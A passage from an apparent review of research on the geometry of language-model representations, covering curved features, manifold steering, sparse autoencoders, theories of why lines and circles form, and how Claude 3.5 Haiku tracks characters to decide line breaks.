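Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and the onion code suits only lists that the network reads back in a fixed order. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that seven language models represent concepts mainly by the angle of the activation vector, although the vector's length affects how stable steering is. This makes an onion code for ordinary concepts less likely, but a model might still use one for a short list.

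### A curve for the mean

Language models also use curves to represent quantities that don't repeat in a cycle. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, raising the mean from 300 to 700 moved the activations along a smooth curve. Changing the standard deviation moved them along another curve.

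Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, so high probe accuracy doesn't show that a quantity has a single direction. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got worse on pairs further up the scale, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature. But accuracy would also drop if the means lay on a straight line, because a threshold between 300 and 350 puts 400 and 450 on the same side. The test is informative about curvature only if the threshold is reset for each pair.

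The steering result is stronger evidence. The researchers moved last-layer activations in a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 towards the average for a mean of 700. When the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation was well above 100. When they instead followed a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

This bend probably arises because the model's scores don't exactly follow a bell shape; the task itself doesn't require a bend. After the last layer, little more than a matrix turns activations into scores, so averaging two activations roughly averages their scores. If the scores give two equally wide bell curves, their average gives a third of the same width, halfway between them. A straight path would therefore have worked if the model's scores had followed the bell shape exactly, even for very unlikely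 numbers.

The model also normally produces wide distributions at times. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but the standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. The straight path may therefore pass through states that the model uses when it is uncertain, although the researchers wanted to change only the mean.

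These curves contradict the one-direction claim, though they fit in a flat subspace. Sarfati and colleagues also tried adding a point on one curve to a point on the other, but this did not reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation. Mean and standard deviation may therefore be one two-dimensional feature rather than two features that are added together.

### Steering along a curve

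In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering more widely. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over all the questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. They then steered from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

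If the weekdays lie on a flat circle, a straight path between two of them passes closer to the centre, so the weekday signal weakens towards the middle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as either day. In the experiment, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any weekday near the middle of the straight path. Probability also jumped from the starting day to a distant one, whereas along the curve it moved through the days in order. The jumps suggest that the days also differ along dimensions outside the plane, because a straight path across a flat circle would still pass through the direction of each intermediate day in turn.

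To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without steering. The distance between a steered output *p* and a point *q* on that curve is

−log(√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …)

which is zero when the two are identical. They took the distance to the nearest such point at each step and averaged it over the path:

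| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths did better by a factor of 2.8 on average, but some of this advantage comes from how the paths are constructed. The curve runs through the average activation for every intermediate answer, so it visits activations typical of the unsteered model, while the straight path uses only the two end points. Comparing the curve with straight lines joining neighbouring averages would be fairer, and would show whether the curvature between those averages matters.

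Wurgaft and colleagues avoided most of this problem by working backwards. They started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to lie on the fitted curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the paths they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.75–0.78, compared with 0.23–0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages (0.47, compared with 0.24).

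The method also worked on a curved surface. After a model had learned a five-by-five grid of words from a random walk, as in the experiments by Park and colleagues, the method could move the model's output along one row or column with little drift into the others.

None of this contradicts the flat-subspace claim. The target is the assumption behind ordinary steering, that one fixed vector has the same effect wherever the activation starts. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies models that generate images from text, expresses the difference in a formula. If γ(*z*) is the point on the curve where a concept has strength *z*, then raising the strength by α means adding

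γ(*z* + α) − γ(*z*)

If the curve is a straight line, γ(*z*) = *c* + *zw*, increasing *z* by α always adds α*w*, the usual steering vector. If the curve bends, the vector to add depends on the starting point.

How much the curvature matters seems to vary by concept. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that some concepts respond to steering more linearly than others. Wurgaft and colleagues studied only concepts that have a known order and appear directly in the output, so their results don't show whether refusal or flattery has a useful curve. They also needed to know the order in advance to fit the curves. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the manifold from unlabelled activations.

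### Curves cut into pieces

A sparse autoencoder can return only directions, so its output can't show that the model's features are one-dimensional. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways an autoencoder might represent a curve. In what the paper calls capture, a few directions span the curve's subspace and together rebuild every point on it. In shattering, each stretch of the curve gets a separate feature. Dilution is between the two, with many overlapping features that each cover a region.

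On synthetic data with known circles, spheres and spirals, autoencoders captured the shapes only when the limit on active features was about right. In Llama 3.1 8B, all five designs tested diluted the curves and needed many more features than a curve's subspace has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some covered a decade, while others were active on years with the same last digit. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team, describes a "cold weather" feature at one end of the curve and an "extreme heat" feature at the other. The two labels alone don't show the scale that connects them.

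Dilution could explain why two training runs find different features, since each run may divide the same curve in different places. It could also explain why steering with one feature often fails, since changing that feature alone may push activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest both explanations but don't test them against alternatives. Partly random autoencoders also do well on standard tests, so the pieces into which an autoencoder divides the curve may not be units the model itself uses.

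To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This correctly sorted the features for days, colours and temperature, while cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. That test involved only three features for each concept. Applied to a whole dictionary, the new method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political leaning, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. They still call the method a workaround, because features that cover several things at once make the groups less distinct.

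### Testing rival shapes

Researchers recognised many of these shapes by looking at plots, where an arc or a few clusters can easily look like a circle. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare candidate shapes numerically. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart any two values should be. If the year runs from 0 to 1, 31 December and 1 January are almost 1 apart on a line but almost 0 apart on a circle.

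The method looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces the candidate's distances *d* as closely as possible. It then calculates the mismatch, called stress, on activations that played no part in the fitting:

stress = sum of (|W*xᵢ* − W*xⱼ*| − *dᵢⱼ*)² / sum of *dᵢⱼ*²

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, circles, half-circles and clusters. Their prompts gave dates for three people and ended with a question. When the question was who did something first, a circle fitted the dates best in almost every model, although a line is enough to order dates within one year. When it was who was born in spring, clusters fitted best. So the best shape depends on the task as well as the concept. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and a year. The researchers warn that this may be an artefact,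 because they spaced the durations in their test that way.

The best-fitting shape often wins by a small margin. For the locations of cities in Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere had a stress of about 0.10 and the next-best shape about 0.12. Tiblias and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 resampled datasets to rank the shapes reliably. This shows which candidate fits best, but the true shape may not be one they tested. They also suggest that a model might keep several shapes for the same feature at once.

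Adding noise along just two of the dimensions the method found made Llama-3.2-3B less accurate, while adding noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. As with the grid for entities and relations, almost any important subspace would pass this test. The same shapes appeared in models that answered no better than chance. As with GPT-2's calendar circles, a good fit therefore doesn't mean the model can use the shape to answer.

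## Why do lines and curves form at all?

Some researchers use the formula that turns activations into probabilities to explain why training puts gender along a line and the weekdays on a circle. Others use regular patterns in how words occur together in the training text.

### Predicting words with dot products

At the end of the network, the model compares its last activation vector for the text *x*, written λ(*x*), with a fixed output vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the dot products into probabilities:

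P(*y* | *x*) = exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)) / sum over all words *y*′ of exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*′))

If we divide the probability of one word by that of another, the sum cancels. Taking the logarithm then gives

log [P(queen | *x*) / P(king | *x*)] = λ(*x*) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds a model assigns between any two words are a linear function of its last activation. This follows from simple algebra and holds even for an untrained model. By itself, it doesn't explain why the difference between "queen" and "king" should be parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man".

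*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why linear representations form. The first uses a simplified setting in which every word has a value for each of several yes–no concepts, such as male or female and royal or not. Some contexts leave a concept open, as "The ruler of the kingdom is a" does with gender. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". Then the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" has the same dot product with each of these contexts' activations as the difference between those for "woman" and "man". If the activations span the whole space, the two differences must be equal.

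Real text often breaks this condition. In a chess report, "she sacrificed her" can be followed by "queen" but never by "king", because of the rules of chess rather than gender.

Their second reason is that training on contexts that settle the gender pulls the difference vectors toward nearly the same direction. When the text is about a female monarch, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and the log odds of "queen" over "king" grow without limit as that probability shrinks. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference vector between the two words, and each step adds multiples of the same context vectors. Suppose these are (1, 0) for female contexts and (−1, 0) for male ones. Let the difference between "queen" and "king" start at (0, 1) and the difference between "woman" and "man" start in the opposite direction, at (0, −1). Training changes only the first coordinate.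 Once that reaches 10 for both, the vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11° apart.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the angle shrinks to zero in the limit, but the vectors grow more slowly as they lengthen, so a model trained for a finite time will keep some misalignment. In their simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. These simulations gave every context its own trainable vector, so they don't model how a real network computes an activation from text.

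The evidence from LLaMA-2-7B was weaker. Jiang and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's last activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, then compared this average with word-pair directions for 27 concepts. It was closest to the directions for related language pairs, but the cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations.

The same formula helps explain why separately trained models have similar structure. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, so does every other model that assigns the same probabilities. Roughly, if two models assign the same probabilities, the dot product of an activation with a difference of output vectors is also the same in both. If the contexts and words are varied enough, one model's vectors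 must then be a linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation keeps parallel lines parallel but can change the angles between other lines.

### Which concepts are at right angles?

Because the probabilities don't fix the angles, the claim that independent concepts are at right angles needs a rule for measuring them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, whose grammatical directions came up earlier, propose one. Suppose four words have these output vectors:

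| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The step for gender is (1, 0) and the step for language is (1, 1), so they are 45° apart. But we could stretch the output vectors and adjust the activations to compensate, which would change the angle without changing any prediction.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if, like gender and language, each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product that gives zero for the directions of any two separable concepts. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of the other. They then use

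⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This amounts to stretching the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, a step known as whitening, and then taking an ordinary dot product. For the four words, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by the language step (1, 1) gives (0, 4), whose ordinary dot product with the gender step (1, 0) is zero.

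The vector (0, 4) is also the right one for steering, because adding it to an activation raises the log odds of "roi" against "king" by 4 and leaves those of "queen" against "king" unchanged. Adding the language step itself would shift both log odds. The matrix therefore connects the direction for measuring a concept with the direction for changing it. Yao and colleagues warned that these two directions can differ. In LLaMA-2-7B, adding the gender vector calculated this way after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In similar contexts, it left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

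The directions for most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under this inner product, and many of the exceptions made sense. For example, the direction for capital letters overlapped with the directions for several language pairs, possibly because German capitalises all nouns. It did not overlap with the direction for French to Spanish, two languages with similar capitalisation rules.

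### Hierarchies, and categories made of nonsense

A concept like "animal" has no natural opposite, so it doesn't come in word pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "eagle". Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with that vector, so the difference between any two animal words' vectors is perpendicular to it. The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" is also perpendicular to it. Each level of a hierarchy would use directions perpendicular to those of the level above.

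They tested this in Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broader and narrower groups. Words they had held out when estimating a category's vector still mostly had the expected dot product with it, while random words had a dot product near zero.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (Golechha and Nandi, 2024) repeated the analysis with categories of random words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and also found right angles. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry with untrained output vectors and attributed this to the whitening.

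To see why, suppose the vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions. Whitening then makes all the words' vectors perpendicular. Declare three arbitrary words to be "bleggs" and the first of them to be a special kind of blegg, a "lant". Along the axes of the three words, the category vectors are

blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

lant = (1, 0, 0)

Their difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is exactly perpendicular to "blegg", even though the categories are meaningless. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular, but random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular anyway.

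Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and added some. One replaced the parent category with a random one, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this result is trivial. If the vectors for a child category and a random parent are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the parent from the child gives a vector at 135° to the parent.

Park and colleagues also used a more convincing baseline. They estimated the parent and child vectors from separate sets of words, so that a nonsense parent and child no longer had words in common. The right angles then vanished for shuffled categories but remained for real ones. This answers part of the objection, but it supports a more modest claim than a geometry of hierarchies. Without shared words, the right angle requires that the mammals used to estimate one vector have something in common with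 the animals used to estimate the other. Any good set of word vectors would probably have that property.

Golechha and Nandi also object that the vectors for joy and sadness are nearly perpendicular instead of opposite. Park's own calculation gives a cosine of 0.22 between them. This near-perpendicularity could be accurate, since people use words for opposite emotions in similar contexts, but it means that steering a model away from sadness under this scheme wouldn't steer it toward joy.

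*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes hierarchies without relying on right angles. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, which divide the space in two. A concept is the region on the correct side of the thresholds for all its attributes. Adding an attribute shrinks the region. Eagles have all the defining attributes of birds and some more, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". The overlap of two concepts is their meet, and the narrowest concept that covers both is their join. For "bird" and "predator", the meet is "bird of prey" and the join might be "animal". Concepts form a lattice if every pair has a meet and a join.

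Xiong proves that attributes with directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. But any table of yes–no answers, even a random one, produces a lattice, so we learn little about language models from the theorem alone. We also have to test whether the directions match real attributes. Xiong did this with five groups of WordNet concepts, including animals, food and events, using attributes that GPT-4o supplied, and reports that the embeddings recover the hierarchies.

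However, Xiong seems to score meets and joins incorrectly. To score a meet, Xiong takes the smaller of the two concepts' values on each attribute, which keeps only the attributes they share. But the meet of "bird" and "predator" is "bird of prey", and birds of prey have feathers even though most predators don't, so the meet should keep the attributes of both concepts.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for hierarchies. It predicts from counts of which words appear near each other that the main directions of variation will separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. The pattern holds in simple word vectors and in language models, and it doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

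### Words and statements that occur together

Word counts may also explain why some relations are linear and others aren't. Lee and colleagues describe two studies that looked for a linear map from the subject of a relation to its object:

activation for the object ≈ W × (activation for the subject) + *b*

This is a looser kind of linearity than a single direction, because the matrix W can rotate and stretch the activation as well as shift it. Evan Hernandez and colleagues found that such a map works for countries and their capitals but fails for companies and their CEOs, although the models had learned both relations well. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that relations in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B tended to be linear when their subjects and objects often occurred together in the training text.

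This is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequency is the cause. The relations also differ in other ways, such as how often the answer changes. A company may have had several CEOs in the years the training text covers, whereas few countries have changed their capital. Training models on versions of the same text with different pair frequencies would test the effect of frequency directly.

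Experiments on word vectors suggest that analogies may depend less on paired words appearing together than on the other words around each of them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". The analogies still worked. The remaining sentences contain plenty of evidence about gender, because each word still occurs with words like "his" and "her".

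Similar reasoning applies to truth. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear with other true ones. Suppose 95% of the statements are true in half of all documents, and 50% are true in the other half. The next statement in a document is then true about 80% of the time after a true one and about 54% of the time after a false one. A model that represents whether the first statement is true can therefore predict the second one better.

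This makes it useful for a model to track truth, but it doesn't determine the format the model uses to represent it. It also makes it useful to track how reliable the current speaker is, which might help explain why the factuality direction in Gemma reversed during the conversation about chakras, where the chatbot had been making false claims for some time.

### How symmetry produces a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain curves with the same statistics. Methods such as word2vec choose word vectors whose dot products approximate how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

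*vᵢ* · *vⱼ* ≈ log [P(*i* and *j* together) / (P(*i*) P(*j*))]

Suppose these scores are 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To find vectors with these dot products, we first find the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), the same list times 2, so its eigenvalue is 2. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 2. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

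Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every season, after we scale it to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two with eigenvalue 2 give

winter = (1, 0), spring = (0, 1), summer = (−1, 0), autumn = (0, −1)

so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 4 adds a third coordinate of 1 to every season, which doesn't tell them apart, and the one with eigenvalue 0 adds nothing. With the third coordinate included, the dot product of winter and spring is 0 + 1 = 1 and that of winter and summer is −1 + 1 = 0, as in the table.

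The circle comes from a symmetry. If we move every season forward by one, the table stays the same, because the scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are.

The calculation can also produce the well-known word analogy. If "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" replace the four seasons, in that order, neighbours share either gender or royal status and opposites share neither, so the same scores are plausible. Both "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" then equal (−1, 1), the gender direction. Lines and circles may therefore have a common origin, with lines representing properties that have two values and circles representing cyclic ones.

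With 12 months, the eigenvectors are waves. One pair completes one cycle per year, the next pair completes two, and so on. When the association between months fades smoothly with the time between them, the slowest waves are the strongest, so a plot along the top two directions shows a clean circle. The faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions, and these can be large. If the association decays exponentially, the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive makes the second pair's loop at least half as wide as the first pair's. Historical years don't repeat, so the theory gives an open curve for them.

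This also explains how a linear probe can read a date from points on a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the fit. To halve the squared error, a probe needs about twice as many directions for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

The predicted curves closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model. Karkada and colleagues then deleted every score for a pair of months from a table covering 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to other seasonal words, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

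The theory assumes a single vector for each word, but language models adjust a word's vector to its context. When the context makes clear that "May" is a month and not a verb, the vectors for the months come closer to forming a circle from layer to layer. Counts of how often pairs of words appear together can't alone explain this change, because it depends on the particular sentence.

### Chords, stars and distances along a curve

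*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. Mathematicians describe a symmetry by its group, a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as shifting all the months forward by one, two or more places. If a group's moves leave the word statistics unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the word vectors, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is. For months, the possible patterns are the waves that Karkada and colleagues found.

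Storan and colleagues tested this on chords in 371 Bach chorales. The 24 major and minor chords can be transposed, which shifts a chord up or down, or inverted, which turns it upside down and exchanges major and minor. The chord statistics are only approximately symmetric under these operations, but an exactly symmetric version accounts for 82% of the variation. The theory predicts from this version that the major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles. Vectors calculated from the chorales had an average cosine of 0.98 with the predictions.

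A neural network trained on chord sequences showed the same circles, with a cosine of 0.91. This test is weaker because Storan and colleagues calculated the predictions from the network's own activations. It shows that the activations have the expected symmetry, but not that this symmetry comes from the statistics of the music.

Storan and colleagues also examined the names of stars and other celestial objects, which other researchers had found on a sphere in language models' activations. For a sphere, the theory predicts additional patterns that vary faster across the sky, like the ripples on the circle of months. These appeared in five of the seven models tested. Word vectors from four old astronomy books placed the objects roughly where they are in the sky, with an average cosine of 0.55. Storan and colleagues calculate that this is about as good as can be expected from so little text.

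In 2025, Alexander Modell and colleagues gave a related account of manifolds that connects the distance between two values of a feature to the length of the path between them along the manifold. If the months form a perfect circle, July is 3.9 times as far from January as February is when measured in a straight line, but six times as far when measured along the circle, which matches the calendar.

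### The gap in the middle of the network

The softmax argument applies to the last layer, and the symmetry proofs concern word vectors that ignore context. Neither covers the middle layers, where experiments find the clearest linear structure. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 for six properties, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. In their survey, non-linear representations appeared most often in the last layer, where we would least expect them given the theory.

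The softmax argument doesn't extend to earlier layers because the layers between them and the output are non-linear. A middle layer could store gender in almost any form, as long as later layers turned it into a direction. The argument also relies on pairs of words that differ in only one concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truthfulness has no such pairs.

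Tom Henighan and Chris Olah suggested in 2023 that networks may tend to store information so that later layers can retrieve it with little computation. This is plausible, since every attention head and MLP starts by taking dot products with the residual stream, much as the softmax does. But an MLP can also decode non-linear representations, and the small recurrent networks with the onion code learned to store information without separate directions when space was limited. Lee and colleagues call the suggestion largely speculative. They also mention work that explains why middle layers often give better representations, but not why those representations should be linear.

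*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures structure across layers directly, by fitting linear maps from a narrow concept at an earlier layer to a broader one at a later layer. These maps can link a name with several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, to a category such as baseball players, which the theory for the last layer can't do. They describe the structure in the middle of the network but don't explain how it arose.

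Comparing when linear structure appears at each layer during training could help to show whether the softmax or word statistics are the main cause. If the softmax is the main cause, the structure might appear in the last layer first and spread backwards. If word statistics are, it should appear early in the word embeddings and spread forwards. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a study that probed a model at several points during training and found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in training.

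## What algorithms have been worked out from the geometry?

A direction or a curve shows only how a model stores a quantity. To find the algorithm, researchers also have to work out what the layers do with that quantity and check each step. One of the most detailed cases is how language models end each line of text before it gets too long, a skill they learn from emails, source code and court rulings.

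### Ending a line in time

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed maximum line width. In their main example the limit is 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right continuation is a line break. If the number were 50 instead of 13, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

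People can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on a line, but a model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. It has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

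The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not separated position in the line from line width. They identified the right quantities from features found without labels. In the aluminum example, some features tracked the width of the previous line, others the position in the current line, and others the distance to the limit.

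### A character count on a curve

Ten features track the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. These features are pieces of a twisting curve, formed by the average activations from an early layer at each count from 1 to 150. Six directions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. As with dates, a linear probe can still predict the count from this curve, with an R² of 0.985.

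The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each of the 150 counts. On a straight line, either the largest counts would need very long vectors or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Separate directions would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues show that squeezing the curve into a few dimensions produces ripples like those Karkada and colleagues predicted for the months.

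Five attention heads in the first layer produce most of the character count. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Whether it still attends to the break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that switches after eight tokens, for example, would push the count towards 32 before the switch and towards higher values afterwards. Each head also adjusts the count when recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

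Each of these five heads adds a vector that lies nearly along one line, and only their sum traces a curve. Together they predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers changed the count in the aluminum example from 42 to some other value *c*:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for *c*

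Intervening in three early layers, at the last two tokens, changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when only the six dimensions containing the curve were changed. Deleting these dimensions made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. This selective effect is better evidence that Haiku uses these dimensions to predict line breaks than a general drop in accuracy would be.

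### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width of each line at the line break, on a similar curve. An attention head then has to compare the two. The curves are useful here because a head attends strongly to an earlier token when a projection of the current activation has a large dot product with a projection of the earlier token's activation.

Suppose a count of *i* lies on a circle at an angle of 2*i* degrees, and a width of *k* lies at 2*k* degrees. If the head's projections rotate the count by 10 degrees, the dot product is

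cos(2° × (*i* + 5 − *k*))

This is largest when *k* − *i* = 5, so the head attends most strongly to the line break when five characters are left, whatever the width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the head could only rescale and shift them, and the dot product would contain the product of the count and the width. That product keeps growing as the count rises, so it has no peak near the end of the line.

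In Haiku, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the attention head projects them. Afterwards, the similarity is almost 1 for pairs in which the width is slightly larger than the count. Another head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its response rises and then falls again. The first of these heads would respond about equally with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku uses about three of them in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs places the possible numbers of characters left at roughly even distances along another curve. In the aluminum example, changing the position on this curve also switched the prediction between a line break and the word.

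### Deciding whether the word fits

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. We can therefore plot them on two axes, counting the space before the word as part of its length. With eight characters left, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and is too long, while "tin" is at (8, 4) and fits. The diagonal where the two numbers are equal separates words that fit from words that don't. In the activation space, this boundary is a flat surface, so the model can make the decision with just a weighted sum and a threshold.

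On real text, a boundary of this kind identified the tokens before a line break with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the right word. The space left on the line would be a fairly good guide on its own, since breaks occur only near the end of a line. Comparing the 0.91 with the AUROC for the space left alone would show how much the length of the word adds.

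The account of this last step is also the least complete. It doesn't explain how the model handles words of several tokens, or how it combines the widths of several earlier lines. A thorough procedure would shift the probability of every word that is too long onto the line break, but Haiku doesn't seem to do that. Its predictions for the next word were quite different when the line breaks were removed from the prompt.

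### Strings that mislead the count

If the account is right, drawing the counting heads' attention away from the last line break should disrupt the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on other kinds of text and found that they sometimes attend to the string "@@". This string appears in listings of changes to code, where it is a sensible place to start counting.

Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example moved some of the heads' attention to it, and Haiku no longer predicted a line break. Of 180 different two-character strings inserted at the same places, most lowered the probability of a break somewhat from the original 0.79 but usually left it as the top prediction. A few strings, most of them related to code or used as separators, had a large effect, and these also tended to shift the heads' attention more. Inserting characters also disrupted Haiku's answer when it was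 asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

The result is convincing because the researchers derived the string from the proposed mechanism. But an inserted string can disturb the model in other ways, so the correlation across the 180 strings is better evidence than the single example.

### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models that anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model put a line break in the right place. GPT-2 models did so 12–20% of the time, and Gemma-2 models 71–78%. Pythia-410m got 64%, compared with 20% for the much larger GPT-2 XL, so size doesn't explain the gap. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more.

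Linear probes could read the position in the line from most of the models:

| Model | Best R² | Layer with the best R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 6 |

In the stronger models, the averages for each position also formed a smooth curve, but the layers where the signal was clearest came later than in Haiku. Three directions usually captured at least 94% of the variation, whereas in Haiku it took six to capture 95%.

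Using a single line width may explain some of these differences. If every line has a limit of 150 characters, the space left is always 150 minus the count, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The later layers might therefore represent the space left, which has the simpler curve of the two quantities in Haiku. The reproduction includes no interventions and doesn't examine the attention heads, so it supports the existence of a curve in these models but not the rest of the algorithm.

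### Adding numbers on a helix

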